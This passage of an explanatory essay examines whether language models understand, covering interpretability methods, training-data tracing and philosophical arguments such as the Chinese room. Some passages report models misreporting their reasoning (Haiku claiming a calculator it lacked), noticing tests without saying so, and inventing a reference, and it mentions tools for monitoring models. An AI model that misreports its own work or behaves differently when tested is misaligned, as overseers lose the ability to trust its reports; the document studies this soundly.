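The models surely drew on techniques from their training text, as mathematicians draw on published work. This kind of retrieval does not count against understanding, because the models still had to combine the techniques into a proof of something new. Retrieval alone is therefore no longer a serious explanation of how they solved this problem.

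Showing that an answer is new is harder outside mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

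Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). Two groups may also have made the same finding independently, since anyone could find the enzyme system in DNA databases.

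If the agents found the system with little guidance, the result is evidence that they can recognise something new in raw data. If someone pointed them towards the right enzymes, much of the insight was human. If the unpublished work had reached the model, the discovery would be retrieval, although nobody has shown that this happened. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need the agents' full instructions and search records, and the dates on which the Copenhagen team shared its material. A search of published papers wouldn't be enough. They could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before those dates. If that model found the same system from the same neutral instructions, neither leaked work nor human hints would be needed to explain the discovery.

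### Why a proof says little about the next conversation

The same company's chatbot may still misunderstand a simple question about a rental contract, despite the refutation. A system can make many attempts at a proof and discard those that fail the check, so one success among thousands is enough. A chatbot usually gives only one reply, which often nobody checks. The system that produced the proof may also differ from the chatbot, as with Anthropic's internal model, which the public could not use.

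A mathematical problem also specifies exactly what is being asked. A person in conversation may leave out a fact, use a word loosely or assume something false, and the model has to notice. A model that is good at proofs is not necessarily good at this. As Leyton-Brown and Shoham observed, understanding always has a scope, and open problems in complexity theory have little in common with tenants' questions. Even the best models of late 2026 could not consistently answer every easy question in Humanity's First Exam.

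Suppose a tenant asks how soon a landlord must return the deposit and mentions halfway through that the property is a shop. Many places have special rules for deposits on homes, and far more people ask about homes than about shops. A model might give the rule for homes and explain it correctly, even though that rule doesn't cover the shop. If the tenant then asked how the law treats shops and homes differently, the model might explain that correctly too, despite having just failed to apply the difference. A better check would be to ask the original question in two new conversations, one about a shop and one about a flat, and see whether the answer changes where the law does.

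## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might connect Dallas with Texas, then Texas with Austin. Or it might have learned from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow text containing both "Dallas" and "capital". The reply is the same either way, and trying other cities may not show which method the model used, because a model can learn many such shortcuts.

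A model's account of how it got its answer is unreliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. Haiku's written steps included using a calculator, but it had none, and its internal activity suggested that it was guessing. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched its written steps.

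Knowing which process a model uses helps to predict its answers to new questions, though Leyton-Brown and Shoham see no need to look inside. A tester has only a limited number of answers, and two processes that agree on all of them may differ on the next question. Looking inside requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for open models such as Google's Gemma, but not for Claude.

### Detecting information with an internal classifier

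As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. These numbers are the model's internal activity. An internal classifier is a simple statistical reader that learns to detect one kind of information in them. Researchers build and test one as follows:

1. They write two sets of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether the thing named in the question exists.
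2. They give the model each question and record the list of numbers, h, at one layer, after the last piece of the question and before any reply.
3. A program finds a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make the score w · h + b high for one set and low for the other.
4. They check the scores of questions that played no part in step 3.

The last step is essential. In Gemma 2-2B, the list has 2,304 numbers, so with only 100 questions, a program can almost always find weights that separate any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss.

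In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave this model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. They left out one question at a time, trained the classifier on the other 99 and scored the one left out. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, every question about an invented thing scored higher than every question about a real one. Yet in a related test the model made up answers to about 70 percent of questions about invented things.

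It is less clear what the classifier detected, because the invented names were obviously invented and it may have picked up on how odd they looked. The size of the numbers that the model assigns to a name before the first layer was enough on its own to sort 83 percent of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one component of the model also separated well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, although their names looked alike. This suggests that the component's activity reflects how familiar a name is, which is different from registering that Norlandia doesn't exist. A harder test would use real places with unfamiliar names. Galeone and colleagues asked about Nauru and Vanuatu only in a later experiment on changing the replies, and they don't report whether the classifier could tell Nauru from Norlandia.

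Another useful control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, the researchers found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues warn that classifiers, and even some causal experiments, can produce equally plausible findings about untrained networks. Galeone and colleagues report no such control for their classifier, though testing it on held-out questions rules out the simplest kind of false result.

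### Changing the activity to see whether the reply changes

A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the internal activity while the model is answering. One way is to subtract the average activity for real things from the average for invented things:

d = average h (invented) − average h (real)

Researchers scale the direction d to a length of 1, choose a strength α, and replace the activation h with h + αd at certain layers as the model writes its reply. Then they compare the new reply with the original. They also have to test random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

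If Gemma used this difference to decide whether to refuse, adding d should have produced more refusals, but it produced fewer. "Failed control" is still too strong a description, because a second direction worked better. Galeone and colleagues built it from words that tend to open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately". It also separated real from invented things, and adding it cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent without making the model refuse any of 50 real questions.

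Control over one aspect of formatting was much better. Gemma normally puts special marks around a certain kind of structured text. A single direction distinguished replies with the marks from replies without them, and adding it at sufficient strength removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

For invented things, the researchers then mixed the cautious direction with a smaller amount of one that favours words like "No" and "cannot". They tried the mixture on 115 questions, including the harder controls:

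| Questions | Desired reply | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 obvious inventions (capital of Karvistan) | Refusal | 40 | 73 |
| 30 plausible inventions (Treaty of Valmora) | Refusal | 13 | 60 |
| 25 well-known facts (capital of France) | Correct answer | 100 | 100 |
| 20 obscure facts (capital of Nauru) | Correct answer | 100 | 95 |
| 10 real names that sound invented (Vanuatu) | Correct answer | 60 | 60 |

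A push towards "No" would be expected to make a model refuse more often, but this push was equally strong for every question and caused only one new error among the 55 questions about real things. The model's activity must therefore have differed between real and invented things in a way that could affect the reply. Without the push, this difference was usually too weak to produce a refusal. The mixing itself may have contributed little, since in a preliminary test on 20 invented things, the cautious direction alone produced 17 refusals and the mixture produced 18.

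The contrast between perfect detection and 70 percent fabrication is also slightly unfair, because the 70 percent comes from a larger set in which half the inventions were plausible. Still, the table shows that the model refused only 40 percent of the obvious inventions before the intervention. Among other small models, Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented thing, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40 percent. The larger Gemma 2-9B resisted the intervention, so it is uncertain whether any of these findings hold for today's leading models.

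The same two methods could help explain a wrong answer to an altered riddle. Suppose the riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the model answers that the surgeon is his mother. If a classifier can detect "father" as the surgeon's relation to the boy just before the answer, the model processed the changed detail but did not use it. If the classifier works on ordinary sentences about parents but does not detect the relation here, the model may not have represented the detail at all because the riddle was familiar.

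### Tracing a two-step answer

To find out how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues first built a more readable stand-in for it. The stand-in approximates the calculations of Haiku's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers named features after the texts that activated them, so one that responds to mentions of Texas was named "Texas". A program then estimated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others and the probability of the reply. The researchers dropped the weak links, grouped similar features and drew the rest as a diagram.

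In the diagram for this sentence, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. A shortcut also bypasses the Texas features. Because the diagram describes only the stand-in, the researchers tested it by changing the activity of Haiku itself.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features, Haiku completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the features that had represented California when the sentence mentioned Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the sentence still said Dallas.

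A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this result. Haiku recalled two facts it must have learned from its training text, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and combined them to answer the question. The same process should work for other cities whose states it has learned. This composition fits the working definition of understanding, since changing the relevant fact changed the answer accordingly.

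The swap does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Both routes lead to "Austin", so they reinforce each other. In an altered puzzle they could lead to different answers, and we can't tell from tracing one sentence which one the model would give.

Other replies are less planned than they look. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb". The model wrote the word, but they found no sign in its activity that it had represented "bomb" as a whole beforehand. It had worked out the letters separately, and it had about a 10 percent chance of writing something like "BOMBO" instead.

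### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Whether Haiku answers a question at all also depends on familiarity. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers basketball, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it has no definitive record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues traced both replies and found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Jordan's name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. Batkin's name does not, so the "can't answer" features stay active and Haiku apologises.

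When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so the diagram leaves out part of the mechanism.

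A familiar name can keep a model from answering "I don't know" even when it lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

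This error shows how a model can retrieve mismatched material. Haiku had learned to connect Karpathy with deep learning, and deep learning with a well-known paper, but had not learned to connect Karpathy with a paper of his own. Recognising his name only made it more likely to answer. The error also involves two steps of recall, like the correct answer about Dallas, so finding several steps inside a model does not by itself show that it understood the question.

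### Searching the training text

A third method looks for the source of a reply outside the network, in the text that trained it. It works only if the developer makes all of that text available, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. The institute's search tool compares a reply with 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion pieces of text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

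1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word somewhere in the training text. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones. To do so, it multiplies together how frequent each piece of text in a stretch is and chooses the stretches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a reply of 458 pieces, it keeps 23 stretches.
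3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match those of the question and the whole reply.

The developers sorted the training text in advance, like an index, so a search takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool found the story's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training text.

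Neither match proves that the model copied the text. Many people have written that they are going on an adventure, and anyone calculating the number of ways to choose four things out of ten will write much the same line. A model could have learned either wording from another document or put it together from more general patterns. Liu and colleagues caution against treating the documents as causes of the reply. Their colleague Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire that a connection makes sense intuitively, but that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause".

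The display can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping stretches can highlight a passage that never appears in full in the training text. If one document contained "the surgeon is the boy's" and another "is the boy's father", the tool could highlight "the surgeon is the boy's father" even if no document contained that phrase.

Better evidence would come from removing a passage from the training text and retraining the model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes such an experiment, designed to replicate an earlier finding that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen them in that exact form. The researchers identified 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo model had memorised, then trained a new model on text from which they had deleted every exact copy. If the new model can still complete a sequence,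 it doesn't need an exact copy to do so, though it may have learned from near-copies.

Finding no match is not evidence of comprehension either, because a small change breaks an exact match. When o1 reused the old chameleon proof with 15 in place of 13, a search for whole sentences would have missed every sentence that contained the new number. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after someone renamed the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments, which occur in many documents, and no longer ranked the true source first.

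Newer tools also search for similar wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one that can search trillions of pieces of text this way. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) have a language model suggest related terms, so that a search for "vicarious trauma" also finds "compassion fatigue". On a standard test of search engines, the key terms alone could reach 70 percent of the relevant documents, and adding terms from Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 85 percent. But the wider search returned nearly four million documents per query, and only 39 percent of the relevant ones remained after the program narrowed the results to 1,000. A document that the search misses could still have influenced the model.

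Where a match falls in the reply matters too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found little overlap with the training text. Of the matching text, 86 percent was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent in the decision itself. A decision of a few words is too short to contain a long, unusual phrase, so the tool would find little there even if the model had memorised the decision. The low share therefore doesn't show that the model worked out its decisions.

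### How much of the process researchers can see

Tracing and interventions give better evidence than text searches, but only about the cases where they work. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams captured only a small part of the mechanism. They published mainly successes. In one less clear case, a patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, an excellent question for distinguishing two possible diagnoses, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the diagnoses or had only associated chest pain with heart trouble. The diagrams also don't show how the model selects which earlier words to use, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity.

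Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the numbers that represent this activity and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. However, the training rewards descriptions for how closely the numbers can be reconstructed from them, not for being true, so researchers have to check them by other means, such as interventions.

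On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. It had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more manageable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

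Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written steps may therefore leave out more of the process than those of older models, and there is no complete account of its internal activity to consult instead.

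## Could any conversation settle whether a system understands?

Most users can't look inside a model, and researchers get only a partial view, so conversation remains the main evidence of understanding. Some philosophers and linguists argue that conversation could never be enough, no matter how long it is or how good the questions are. They disagree about what it leaves out, and therefore about what other evidence would be enough.

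### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test purely by lookup. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which the machine's lines are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It repeats this after each new line from the interrogator, choosing only from stored conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

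Unlike Cleverbot, this machine never gives a reply that was meant for a different question. Altering a riddle wouldn't expose it, because the programmers have covered the altered version too. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything clever it says, including its puns.

Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity but is not intelligent, so the definition is wrong. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, so the argument applies equally to understanding. It doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. Block compares it to a definition of life that accidentally counts paper clips as alive. We could reject that definition without having a better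 one.

Someone can avoid this conclusion by accepting that the machine is intelligent, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition does imply that it understands. Block's best answer is the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method, so we already accept that a good performance can mislead us about the performer. Block can hold this view without requiring humanlike processing, and he also imagines Martians who reason quite differently from people and are just as intelligent.

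### The size of the machine

Suppose a conversation is 100 words long, less than a minute of speech, and the speakers know 20,000 words. The number of possible sequences is

20,000^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 1.3 × 10^430

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates a figure of 10^400 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and compares it with the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

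Most of these sequences are gibberish, so the calculation gives too high a number. Block's own estimate counts only meaningful sentences. He assumes there are 10^15 of them, each 20 words long, and that an hour holds 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He also suggests two ways to save space. The machine could store a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so that only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities. The test could also be in Basic English, a simplified form with 850 words. The table applies both methods to the 100-word conversation, assuming that the interrogator types half of it.

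| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All sequences of 100 words | 10^430 |
| One stored reply to each possible input | 10^215 |
| The same in Basic English | 10^146 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by Shieber, the referee at the first Loebner contest, summarises a calculation of how much information space can hold and how fast information can travel. It implies that a machine relying on memorised replies could pass only a test lasting a few seconds. Block had replied to such objections that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so the machine could fit in a space the size of a head. But Block's argument doesn't depend on this, because the machine only has to be logically possible.

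Block also describes a more realistic machine. Because people get bored and misread things, a program that only had to do as well as an ordinary person might manage with fewer stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes such hybrids, requiring that the program be exhaustive and not depend on vaguely imagined tricks. That is fair in a debate about definitions, but hybrids are the main concern in practice, since Eugene Goostman was one.

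### Proof and evidence

The definition still fails even though the machine is impossible, but that impossibility makes conversation better evidence. Shieber (2006) proposes treating a passed Turing test as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, but anyone who saw this would conclude that the coin was biased. Similarly, if a system keeps giving sensible replies to new questions that someone else chose, we can dismiss the idea that it has stored all the replies.

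This applies to language models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. If each takes up 16 bits, the whole model occupies about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, far too few for even the smallest table above. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the sceptical view treats these models as approximations of Block's machine, and argues that findings about their internal workings don't fit that view. However, a model too small to store every conversation can still store thousands of riddles, so its answer to a particular question could still be memorised.

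Choi turns the contrast between storing and computing into a measure. If N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits, its "intelligence density" is

I = log₂ N / C

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so I = 6.6 / 700, or about 0.01, and I falls as the table grows. A program that uses a general method of multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its I rises without limit. Choi says that such a program knows multiplication and that the table has only memorised it.

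Oddly, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition by this standard, even if its answers match the program's exactly, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. The measure also requires more than a transcript, since a tester would have to know how large the system is as well as how many different things it gets right.

### The Chinese room

Block allows that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems could be intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story and another is a set of questions about it. The story might be about a man who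 storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, and a question might be whether he ate it. The rules are so good that Searle's answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they are about a hamburger. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing he lacks.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders respond that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the Chinese one would know only that "squiggle-squiggle"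 is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". By the same reasoning, he says, his stomach would understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

The comparison with the stomach is weak because a stomach, unlike the room, can't answer questions about a restaurant story or change its answers suitably when a detail changes. But the systems reply shows only that the whole room might understand even if one part doesn't, which leaves open whether it does.

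Choi argues that the rulebook must contain a method of calculation, because visitors could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers and no finite book can list all the answers. The room is therefore not a version of Block's machine. This alone wouldn't persuade Searle, who allows the rules to be any program. But Choi also claims, and Searle denies, that in any subject where answers can be right or wrong, meaning requires only choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order.

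The room understands the story in the working sense that researchers can test, because its answers are correct and would change if the story had the man enjoying his hamburger. Searle would call this a metaphor, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Neither a conversation nor an inspection of the program could change his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes. He would therefore accept only evidence about whether a system has the same causal powers as a brain. Trott is frustrated that Searle's argument doesn't make clear which mechanisms would be sufficient.

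The Chinese room is an argument about understanding, though it is easily mistaken for one about consciousness, which is a separate question. The man in the room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness is not sufficient for understanding a language. It is harder to say whether consciousness is necessary. Trott's essay opens with Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient, but Trott deliberately sets that claim aside. He points out that hardly anyone thinks a program needs experiences to identify the nouns in a sentence, and he wants a definition of understanding that doesn't require experiences either. Riddles and nonsense questions can test understanding in this sense, but not whether a system feels anything.

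### The octopus

Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it finds patterns so well that it can eventually predict how one of the islanders would reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

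The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it can only offer praise that would suit any invention. Finally, when a bear attacks and the islander asks for help making a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between language and something outside it, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. They therefore argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". If the islander is satisfied with the praise, it is because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did.

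The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus will fail when something new happens. As a prediction about language models, this has held up badly, since current models can give sensible advice about bears and catapults. The second is that even an octopus that gave good advice wouldn't know what "bear" refers to, and no reply it could send would refute this.

One objection is that text carries a lot of information about the world. People write about the same things, so the relations between their words partly reproduce the relations between those things. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a small example. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model from scratch on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using only each trip's start, destination and sequence of turns. The model sometimes made impossible moves, such as jumping over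 streets, and they concluded in 2024 that it was far from having learned the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal activity. They traced the errors to a later step, where the model had to locate the taxi on the map.

So a model can learn the layout of a city's streets from symbols alone. This doesn't show that it connects this layout with real streets, which is what Bender and Koller call meaning. Taxi directions also follow the layout of a city much more closely than ordinary writing follows the world.

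A second objection is that many models no longer learn from text alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses "large language model" for systems that also process images. The octopus argument doesn't apply to these systems as it stands. Trott reports that Bender and Koller allow that models with other kinds of input, or ones trained through social interaction, could achieve partial understanding. It is unclear how much images add. Misread images caused most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) notes that these models' knowledge still appears disembodied, meaning it doesn't come from sensing and moving.

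Bender and Koller would accept evidence about how a system was trained, in particular whether anything connected its words with the world. A transcript can't show this, but a developer could document it, unlike what Searle requires.

### What "stochastic parrot" means

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", which has since become a slogan. "Stochastic" means that chance is involved. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as haphazardly stitching together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". This description rests on the same view of meaning as the octopus story. It is compatible with a model producing sentences that nobody has ever written.

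People, including Trott, now often use the phrase for a stronger claim, that models only repeat their training text with small changes. The invented-language results of Zimmerman and colleagues and the new mathematical proofs count heavily against this claim. Neither refutes the original claim about meaning, since Bender and her colleagues could reply that proofs and invented languages are also just form. The word "haphazardly" is harder to defend, because haphazard stitching doesn't produce machine-checked proofs.

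A critic can easily switch from one claim to the other, citing a model's blunders as proof that it only parrots and dismissing its successes as form without meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a similar habit, which it traces to the assumption that a system either has a mental ability at the human level or lacks it entirely. On that assumption, any task at which people do better proves that the ability is missing, and critics can attribute the model's successes to memorisation. The paper argues that it is too early to rule out understanding, and that new evidence about models' abilities and internal workings deserves careful evaluation.

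### Can we do without the word?

Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model will still distinguish understanding from its absence under another name, even if they try to avoid this dispute by talking only about statistics.

In one example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and receives an unusual diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model has learned how the disease produces its symptoms or only which medical words tend to occur together. This is the difference between understanding and parroting, even if she uses other words for it. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help her tell which it is, and neither does calling its output "pattern matching", because both descriptions apply equally to good diagnoses and ridiculous ones.

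The doctor could rely on the model's track record instead, but a score of 95 percent on a medical test might come from shortcuts. In one experiment, an older model learned to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it did so partly by using the actors' names. Swapping in a different actor's name often reversed its classification. The doctor could look for the model's results on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is still trying to identify.

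This argument convincingly shows that we need the distinction. It doesn't show that any particular model understands, or that the doctor needs understanding in Searle's sense. She could instead say that the model "tracks the structure of the disease" and avoid the word "understands", which Queloz and Beckmann agree raises misleading expectations. For example, we expect people who explain how to add to use the same method themselves. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but internally it had estimated that the answer was near 92 and separately worked out that the last digit was 5.

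Queloz and Beckmann would keep the word "understanding" but change what counts as evidence for it. On their account, a model understands what it is doing if it has internal mechanisms that reflect how the subject works, it applies them correctly to the case, and they control its reply. No transcript can show all this, and a bad one can't rule it out. In a study of models that had to balance brackets, reliable mechanisms were present but unreliable ones outweighed them. When researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent. GPT-4o's attempt to rhyme "soft" with "out" could have a similar cause, so Queloz and Beckmann think it premature to call the model's understanding of rhyme an illusion.

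A doctor can't carry out such an inspection. Even after a complete one, somebody would still have to check the mechanism's answers on new cases to find out whether it deserves trust.

### A real conversation without understanding

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that a machine that simulates conversation really does converse, just as a computer that multiplies really does calculate and a chess program really does play chess. Many people would say that the machine only simulates conversation because it doesn't understand, much as a simulated storm produces no rain.

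On this view, people converse when they address each other, respond to what the other has said, challenge it, and change what is under discussion. A researcher might propose a hypothesis to a language model, dispute the model's objection, and receive a revised objection. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text stays the same whatever the reader asks. Denis holds that the exchange with the model is a real conversation even if the model is not conscious and understands nothing.

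Denis considers the objection that speakers also take on commitments. A person who makes a promise is answerable for it, while a model's promise may not commit anyone and its apology need not express remorse. Denis accepts that this difference is fundamental and calls such conversations asymmetrical but still real. The comparison with chess won't persuade someone who thinks conversation requires people to be answerable for their words, because players don't make promises by moving pieces.

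On this position, a transcript is nearly all the evidence needed, since it records who took up or challenged what. Block's machine is still a difficult case, because its transcript could look exactly the same as a language model's. The machine's replies come from predetermined dialogues, and which reply it gives depends on what the interrogator says. Denis stresses that a language model's replies aren't predetermined in this way.

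A real conversation can also be full of falsehoods. In another of Denis's examples, a researcher asks a model for sources and receives a plausible reference to a publication that doesn't exist. The researcher objects, and the model revises its answer. The exchange is conversation by Denis's standard, but the researcher discovered the error by looking up the reference.
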